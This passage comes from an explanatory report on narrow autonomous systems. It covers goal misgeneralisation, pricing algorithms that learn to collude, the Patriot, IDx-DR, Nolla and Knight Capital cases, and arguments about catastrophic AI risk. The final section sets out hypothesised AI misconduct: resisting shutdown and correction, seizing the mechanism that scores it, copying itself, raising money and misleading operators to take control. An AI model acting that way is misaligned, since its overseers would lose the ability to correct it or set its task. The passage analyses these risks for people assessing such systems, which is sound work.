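The proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A second program searches for training levels with a large gap. The agent that always runs right has a gap of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on levels with displaced coins, so the program would soon add many levels with displaced coins to the training. In the experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, although they sometimes still produced agents that followed the proxy. The remedy also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, so it would not have corrected the boat's behaviour, because the boat's reward was wrong on the normal course.

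### Lost or heading for the wrong place

A system can fail in unfamiliar conditions without pursuing any goal. A robot vacuum stuck on a thick rug has no proxy goal, and neither does an X-ray model that gives a meaningless answer for a photograph of a contract. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability failure and distinguish it from a goal failure. They consider goal failures potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to do a great deal of damage, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents.

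They also proposed a way to tell the two apart. Take the path $\tau$ that the agent followed, and compare how probable it is if the agent was heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent was following fixed reactions with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average, where "agt" stands for an agent with a goal and "dev" for a device without one. In a small grid, an agent that went straight to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square had a probability of about 7 per cent.

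The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems, so an assessor usually has to judge by eye whether the behaviour is skilful. The definition also does not formally specify how low a "low" reward is, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out. The assessor can address this by choosing a pass mark before looking at the results.

A learned proxy and a departure from the operating domain can occur together. If CoinRun's developers had declared that their agent was only for levels with the coin at the end, moving the coin would have taken it outside its domain, and the proxy would explain what it did there. Both findings belong in the report because they call for different repairs. The developers could address the proxy by training the agent on more varied levels, and the operator could prevent the departure by keeping the agent away from levels it wasn't built for.

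### High prices that nobody programmed

Pricing software can produce results that nobody expected even when its objective is exactly what the owner wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm's program keeps a table of the expected profit from each price in each situation, and updates the table as it runs. The basic version has two firms and 15 possible prices. Each program receives only the last price each firm charged, so there are 225 possible situations.

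The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment kept the prices high. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, add evidence from a real market: German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, which was true of about 20 per cent of stations.

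Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the main figures in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but the effect came from stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Assad and colleagues report that margins in these small markets did not rise if only some of the stations adopted. Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because a lone adopter would have benefited from it too. But nobody outside the companies knows what the software learned, or whether neighbouring stations used the same product, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies.

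Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) later examined the simulations more closely in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off the learning and then varied one thing at a time. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the trained pairs averaged 0.67.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Forced one program to cut its price | The rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, as in the original study |
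| Forced one program to raise its price | The rival's price also fell, in 960 pairs |
| Gave each program a partner from another training run | The index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculated the most profitable way to deviate | It raised the deviating program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average |

Punishment is supposed to make undercutting unprofitable. The brief price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but a better-planned deviation would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try one. The rival's reaction to a price rise also fits badly with a rule for deterring cuts. The programs seem to have learned a habit specific to each pair, which mostly disappears when either program is paired with one it did not train with.

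The German petrol stations behaved differently. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to react to a price rise. The audit of the simulations therefore doesn't rule out a punishment strategy in the stations' software.

Other recent work also suggests that programs can arrive at high prices without a strategy of retaliation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds this with much simpler programs, which estimate demand and then choose the best price under that estimate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a group of studies in which programs' statistical mistakes lead to high prices. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn collusive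 pricing in which each program's strategy is the best reply to the other's, and learn it much faster than Q-learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice "now substantial". Most of the research, though, concerns markets with two sellers, and collusion is harder to sustain with more.

Economists can tell whether the programs' task changed without settling the mechanism. In the simulations, each program's objective was its own firm's profit throughout, and the profits were high. The firms would have had no complaint about that objective, but their customers would have, because it gave no weight to competition. Whether an objective is misspecified therefore depends partly on whose wishes it is supposed to reflect.

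When developers fix an objective, they settle what earns reward but leave open how the system will earn it, which is why the boat could circle and the pricing programs could keep prices up. They also leave open what the system will pursue in conditions that training didn't cover, as the CoinRun agent showed.

### Running the checks

The change history is usually the easiest place to start. The assessor compares the date when the behaviour began with the dates of software updates, new settings, new data sources and new instructions. For example, a software update that raises the penalty for each step can make a cleaning robot stop visiting a distant room, even though its owner has changed nothing. A matching date may be a coincidence, so the assessor should undo the change, if possible, and see whether the old behaviour returns.

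The history has to include inputs as well as settings, because even a small input can greatly affect the result. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, it found only fairly large sets. When they ran the experiment again and told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets. An observer who didn't know about the hint might have thought AlphaEvolve had suddenly adopted a new goal.

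The history of changes also has to go back far enough. In a 2021 draft of the petrol station study, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, so an assessor who looked only at the previous month's changes would have missed the adoption.

Next, the assessor should compare the logs with the operating domain. This works only if the logs record the relevant conditions. If a vacuum doesn't record the floor type, its log won't show that it was on a thick rug. The assessor should also compare the conditions with those in training, because a written description of the domain may omit something nobody thought important. CoinRun's developers might well have listed the types of enemy and obstacle but left out the coin's position.

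Then the assessor uses the training objective to score both the system's recorded actions and the behaviour people expected. Suppose the vacuum in the hall earns 1 point per metre driven with its brush running. If it drove 400 metres in circles and would have managed 250 in the cluttered bedroom, the problem is in the objective. If its makers instead score it on dirt collected, and it picked up 2 grams in the hall when it could have collected 30 in the bedroom, cleaning the bedroom would have scored higher and the problem is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction: a system scores high on its training reward if the reward was misspecified, and low if the system has misgeneralised.

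When a system scores low in unfamiliar conditions, the assessor should run an experiment that changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. For the vacuum, the assessor could lay a pale sheet over part of the dark hall floor. If the machine moves to the part that is still dark, it has probably learned to seek dark floors. If it keeps circling until somebody covers the mirror, its sensors were the problem. If the assessor changed the floor and the mirror at once, they couldn't tell which one mattered. A single trial could also be misleading if the system's behaviour is partly random.

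A real revision of the task is the hardest cause to establish. Ruling out the other four isn't enough, because the assessor may have overlooked a change that somebody made. The assessor should also have positive evidence that the system altered its own standard and that no further standard under people's control guided the change. New weights alone aren't evidence of this, since ordinary learning changes them too.

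One useful test is to restore a copy of the system from before the behaviour began, including its settings and any stored memory, and give it the same inputs several times. If the old copy also drives in circles, the tendency was already there and the vacuum didn't acquire a new task when the behaviour began. If only the current system does it, the assessor should list every difference between the two and find out who or what made each change.

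## Deployed systems in defence, medicine and trading

Armed forces, clinics and stockbrokers have let narrow systems act on their own for years, and some of the results are on public record. The weapons, medical software and trading software described below can do their main job without help but cannot choose a different one. Even so, the weapons have killed allied airmen, and the trading software lost its owner more than $460 million in a morning.

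### Weapons that fire once switched on

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Once a sailor puts it in automatic mode, it searches the sky, identifies threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it hit. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds, so a person who had to approve each burst would often be too late.

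The Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, does a similar job at longer range against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can run it semi-automatically, approving each launch, or automatically, watching it and stepping in to stop it if necessary. This was a short list of decisions for a battery in the 2003 Iraq war.

| Decision | Who decides | When | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
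| What to defend, and from where | Commanders | Before deployment | Higher command |
| What counts as an incoming missile | The manufacturer and the army | Before deployment | The army, by changing the criteria |
| Automatic or semi-automatic mode | Commanders and crew | Before an attack | Headquarters |
| What a radar track is | Software | Within seconds | The crew, if they have other information |
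| Whether to fire | Software in automatic mode, otherwise the crew | Within seconds | The crew or headquarters, briefly |

In automatic mode the battery has high execution autonomy, since it can go from detection to launch alone. It has no task-setting autonomy, because it can't change the criteria that mark out a missile, such as speed, height and direction of flight. Somebody would have to change them to make it fire at something else in the same sky. By the test for task selection, it picks targets as a Mars rover picks rocks, using criteria that people set.

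### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The jet also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them and fired.

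The ministry listed "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, but it was referring to the crew rather than the machine. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, and would have benefited from more outside help.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, and headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready". The order was meant as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

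A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but the system fired at the F/A-18 without human approval. In both cases the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile, and the people in charge had little independent information to check the classification against.

The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war found that the battery's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

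Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one in 10,000 of the roughly 41,000 sorties for a missile. It would then raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all its alarms would be friendly aircraft. If it mistook one in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms against nine real ones. The real error rate per sortie isn't known, because one sortie could pass several radars or none. Still, a battery that performed very well on a test range with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft could be dangerous where friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

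People can make the same mistake with better information. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system showed it climbing. Defenders of automatic weapons are therefore right that leaving the decision to fire to a person does not guarantee a good decision.

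### Why people dispute the choice of target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches on such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The ICRC is concerned that this person doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

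The ICRC can therefore object even if it accepts that people supplied the criteria. The laws of war require attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both judgements depend on the circumstances at the time. A profile written months earlier might describe a tank accurately but not account for a family sheltering behind it, whereas a similar omission when the target is a rock only wastes a laser shot.

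How much this matters depends largely on what the profile describes. Very few civilian objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, so a profile for anti-ship missiles can be fairly safe if the crew keep friendly aircraft away. In 1996, however, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. A profile for "enemy fighter" would be far worse, because a farmer may carry a rifle and a soldier may be trying to surrender. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects. It wants limits on the rest, for example on the types of target, the area and the length of time.

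US policy also depends on who chooses the target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition had said "human operator", but the new edition defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. A Phalanx from the 1980s therefore counts as autonomous, while a far more sophisticated drone doesn't if its pilot picks every target.

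The Department of Defense directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons like the Phalanx and the Patriot can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they protect a crewed site or vehicle from attacks that are very fast or come in very large numbers. The 2012 edition excluded "selecting humans as targets" from this exemption, and the 2023 edition limits it to weapons used against equipment.

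The earlier edition also required that, if an uncrewed vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its radio link, the weapon not pick any target that an operator hadn't already selected. Without such a rule, an enemy could turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one by jamming the radio.

Just Security describes an update to the directive as pending, so the wording may soon change. It also says that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

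There is still no international treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within one year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says the talks broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November because Russia objected. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both the United States and Russia.

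The states settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks will continue until 2028. Until then, each country mostly sets its own rules on who may choose a target, in addition to the general laws of war.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and within minutes the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore.

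In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, "autonomous" means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The software picks out patients who should see a specialist but doesn't make a final diagnosis. The manufacturer also takes on liability by contract, an unusual arrangement that gives an injured patient someone besides the clinic to make a claim against.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study behind the FDA's decision. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff used the system after taking a standard training course. Certified photographers then took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and three-dimensional scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on an established scale. This was a demanding comparison for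 the software because the graders had more detailed images.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent, against a target of 85 per cent set in advance, and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, against a target of 82.5 per cent. The uncertainty range for sensitivity was 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly under the target. The system could produce a result for 96.1 per cent of patients.

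In the trial, 23.8 per cent of patients had the disease. At that rate, 238 of every 1,000 patients with usable photographs would have it, and the software would refer about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 people without the disease, a quarter of all its referrals. In a clinic where only 10 per cent of patients had the disease, almost half of the same software's referrals would be unnecessary. As with the Patriot, the false alarms depend on who or what the system examines.

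The result also depends on the definition of the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study that compared the system with three retinal specialists. The system's sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading scheme and 68 per cent under another, although its output for each photograph was the same. An assessor who reads a sensitivity figure in a brochure should ask which grading scheme it refers to.

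### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A prescription goes further than a referral, because a patient may start using the drug before any doctor has looked at the case. In October 2026 the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues first-time acne prescriptions to adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software proposes a treatment in 10 to 15 minutes.

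ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI in Utah's acne pilot can select only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. All the drugs are applied to the skin, and the pilot doesn't cover severe acne. If a patient needs something else, the case goes to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

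| Decision | IDx-DR | Nolla's software |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The clinic, within the FDA's limits | Adults who sign up, within the state's limits |
| Which answers are possible | The developers and the FDA | The company and the state |
| Which answer this patient gets | Software | Software; physicians approve it for the first 100 patients |
| What happens next | The patient and an eye specialist | The patient, with a physician available by message |
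| Whether to cover a new condition | The manufacturer and the FDA | The company and the state, in writing |

IDx-DR has high execution autonomy for reading photographs and none for treatment. Nolla's software starts with little execution autonomy and gains more as the physicians supervise it less. Neither has any task-setting autonomy. Surgeons keep continuous control of most surgical robots, although a robot in an operating theatre looks much more independent than an app.

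Published accounts agree that the physicians step back in three stages, but they differ on the details.

| Stage | Becker's Hospital Review | ASCO AI in Oncology | The company, as quoted by ABC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription | A physician approves each prescription | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| Second stage | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Daily reviews afterwards, for 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
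| Third stage | A weekly sample | A weekly sample | A 10 per cent sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

Bruce (2026) gives the Becker's version in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ABC News gives the company's version in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The binding version is the safety protocol attached to the company's contract with the state.

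Before each new stage, the company says, physicians must have agreed with the software at least 95 per cent of the time, no patient may have had a serious adverse event, and the state has to approve in writing. These are sensible conditions, but the first stage is too small for them to prove much. If the true rate of serious events is $p$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still have a 5 per cent chance of going unseen is roughly

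$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 patients that is 3 per cent, which would be worryingly high for an acne cream. For 500 patients it is 0.6 per cent. Small samples also leave the agreement rate uncertain. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 89 and 98 per cent. Physicians also see the software's proposal before they judge it, which may make them more likely to agree.

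The final stage relies on sampling. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. If a physician checks 100 of the prescriptions at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the wrong ones. This is probably acceptable for a mild skin cream, especially as side effects trigger their own review, but it would be a poor arrangement for a blood thinner.

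The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), fixes the task more firmly than the software does. It relaxes state rules only for the services in the company's approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the software's outputs. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. If the service expands in these ways, people will have changed the task, and the decision list will need new entries even if nobody retrains the model.

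Some doubts are about law and process. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office told KSL that board members did take part in developing the acne pilot.

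### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes making share trades that nobody wanted. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the causes.

The software, called SMARS, was a router. It received a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the stock exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. For a parent order of $Q$ shares, the rule is simple:

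$$\text{keep sending child orders while } F < Q$$

where $F$ is the number of shares traded so far. An order for 1,000 shares, filled 100 at a time, should stop after ten child orders.

SMARS also contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it back on, it would keep sending orders as if $F$ stayed at zero.

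In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to review it.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up owning some $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

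| Decision | Who decided | When | What could have overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shares to trade, and how many | Customers | Before the market opened | Knight, by rejecting the order |
| Which code ran on each server | Knight's technicians | From 27 July | A second technician, if the procedure had existed |
| How to split an order | Software | In fractions of a second | Nothing in real time |
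| When an order was complete | Software, with a broken count | Continuously | A check of outgoing against incoming orders, which Knight lacked |
| When to stop the router | Knight's staff | After about 45 minutes | An automatic limit, which Knight hadn't connected |

The router had complete execution autonomy, in that no person approved its orders, but it had no task-setting autonomy. It didn't learn, search for a strategy or generate goals, and many people wouldn't call it AI. Its unexpected behaviour came from a change that people had made, which was visible in the deployment history. Knight had let fast software spend its money without a working way to stop it quickly.

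Knight had warning signs both before and after the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, lagged when trading was heavy, and wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders.

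Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they guessed was at fault, from the seven healthy servers. The orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. Knight should have disconnected the router before removing the code. Undoing a recent change is usually a good way to find the cause of odd behaviour, but Knight did it on live servers while the orders were still going out. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

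### What predicted the harm

A narrow action space helped less than one might expect. In a sense, the Patriot had the narrowest of all, since it could only fire or not fire at each track. The router could only send orders to buy and sell shares. Nolla has more options than the Patriot but is much less dangerous, because every cream on its list is mild. An assessor should therefore consider what the worst permitted output would do and how many times the system could produce it before somebody noticed.

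| System | Worst likely error | How fast errors can add up | Chance for people to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, automatic mode | Shooting down a friendly aircraft | One launch is enough | Seconds, before the launch |
| IDx-DR | Missing a patient who needs treatment | One patient at a time | Usually weeks or months, if the patient returns |
| Nolla's software | The wrong cream, or a missed condition | One patient at a time | Usually days, through check-ins and reviews |
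| Knight's router | An unwanted trade | About 1,500 trades a second | Minutes, but no prepared way to stop |

The levels of autonomy would have been a poor guide to how dangerous a system was. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, killing two people, was at about 5 because the crew approved the launch. IDx-DR is higher, at about 7, because it completes its reading and then reports. If the army had moved every Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode, the rating would have dropped and the F/A-18 might have survived, but the crew who fired at the Tornado would still have seen the same misleading track on their screen.

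For errors that repeat, a rough estimate of the damage is

$$H = r \times h \times T$$

where $r$ is the number of errors per minute, $h$ the average harm from each, and $T$ the number of minutes until somebody or something stops the system. At Knight, $r \times h$ was about $10 million a minute. Cutting $T$ from 45 minutes to one would have cut the loss to around $10 million, with the same software, the same bug and the same level of autonomy. The estimate is crude, because large positions cost more per share to sell, but it shows why a stop was worth so much.

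For the Patriot, $T$ is the wrong thing to work on, because a stop that works only after the first error comes too late to prevent the first death. Better information before the launch might have saved the three airmen: criteria that fitted Iraq's actual missiles, reliable identification signals and a direct link to headquarters. IDx-DR is in between. A patient whose case is missed could go blind before the next screening, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for that screening to catch it, so the system's safety depends partly on regular appointments.

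Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and two of them are famous because they failed. Most Patriot batteries in Iraq never shot at a friendly aircraft, and routers like Knight's handle enormous numbers of orders without trouble. But an assessor can easily collect the facts that mattered in these cases and note next to each row of the decision list how bad one error would be, how quickly errors could repeat, and whether the person or device meant to intervene has the time and information to do it.

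Knight could have drawn on its own experience for the last of these, because one of its other trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

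## What task-setting has to do with catastrophic risk

Knight's router lost more than $460 million without choosing its own task. AI researchers usually reserve the word "catastrophic" for far larger harms, such as the deaths of millions of people or a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the best-known arguments about loss of control, the machine causes such harm by pursuing its original objective, not by replacing the job people gave it with one of its own.

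### Catastrophe with a fixed objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if a machine's objective leaves out something people care about, the machine does more damage as it gets better at pursuing that objective. In one of his hypothetical examples, a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic does so with a chemical reaction that uses up much of the oxygen in the air.

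A smaller example shows why competence makes this worse. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of water between a factory and a river, starting at 50 each, and its objective counts only the factory's share. Without changing that objective, a weak controller that can move only 10 units leaves the river with 40, while a strong one that can move all the water leaves the river dry.

Russell also agrees with Omohundro that a capable machine would have a reason to resist being switched off. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a system would have reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings, since both help with almost any goal. They also worry that a system could take over the mechanism that scores it and give itself the maximum score. It would then have a reason to stay running so that the rewards continue.

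If a machine blocked every attempt to correct it, people could not change its criterion, even if the machine never changed the criterion either. So an assessor who looks only for new goals could miss the more important change, that people have lost the ability to set the task.

A system with broad abilities could take control from people without choosing a new task. It would have to do things like copying itself to other computers, raising money and misleading its operators. Someone could argue that because nobody assigns those jobs, a machine that never takes up a new job will never do them. That is a good argument about a crop sprayer, but it fails for a system with broad abilities because raising money can be a step towards almost any task. Such a system only has to generate goals that serve its existing task, without revising the standard by which it judges them.

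The two parts of Russell's argument apply differently to narrow systems. The part about bad objectives applies to any system with enough influence. His example is the software that picks posts for social media users, which can get more clicks by nudging people towards views that make them easier to predict. It can do this without representing people's opinions, and it reaches billions of people. How much real recommender systems have changed people's views is disputed. The part about the off switch does not apply to narrow systems such as AlphaZero, which cannot foresee being switched off or prevent it.

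### Where Aguirre and Bengio locate the danger

Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as the breadth of a system's abilities, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. Only humans have so far combined all three at a high level, which is why a machine that did so could replace them.

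In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre gives examples of systems with only one of the three properties. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, a champion Go program, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and would take major effort to manage. Aguirre calls all of these systems "Tool AI" if people can control them. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and AI that people can't control to a pet tiger.

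He says only that tools are "probably, in principle" manageable, provided that they stay roughly as powerful as the best systems of early 2025 and that institutions cooperate. The best systems are now well past that level, so his reassurance still applies to most narrow products but only partly to general ones.

Bengio and colleagues similarly attribute the danger to three factors: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They hold that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

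Scientist AI is a proposed system that would not pursue goals and would have very few ways to act on the world. One part generates theories to explain observations. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the evidence. The system outputs only probabilities. Each question has one correct answer given the theories, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world.

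Their test for goal-directedness is very easy to meet. They write that a classifier trained in the standard way has no preferences, but that it does have them if its developers count errors on one class twice as heavily. By that test, the hospital's pneumonia model becomes goal-directed if its developers multiply the loss on missed cases by five, though this change makes it no more dangerous in the relevant sense. The model is safe because it has two possible outputs and contains information only about X-rays.

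Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents such as self-driving cars "might be operated safely" if their abilities are limited enough, but they warn that narrow systems could collude. They and Aguirre each list three dangerous ingredients, and neither list includes task-setting. A system could have all three ingredients from either list while working on a goal that a person typed in.

### Tools, services and the pressure to automate

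The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in a 2012 post criticising the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. He thought that nearly all existing software allowed this and that very advanced AI probably would too.

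People objected that a tool might do something dangerous to collect more data. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data $D$ as fixed and can recommend collecting more, which people may then approve. Others said that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. Karnofsky accepted that this might happen, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

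Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a different way to get broad ability without one broad agent. Companies develop AI services such as translation, each of which can have a bounded task. If one service develops new services, the collection could eventually do almost anything, with people choosing what it makes. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler warns that such services could help bad actors, could make dangerous agents easier to build, and might start to behave like an agent in ways that need more study.

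This creates a problem for anyone who assesses narrow systems one at a time. A translation service and a chess program are both narrow. But a set of services that can train a new narrow system for any request is general as a whole, even if every part would pass an inspection. The assessor has to assess the whole set as well as the systems it produces.

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, thinks people won't stick to tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he gives two reasons. The economic one is that a person who has to approve each action slows everything down. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time for each decision, and engineers make the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

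$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

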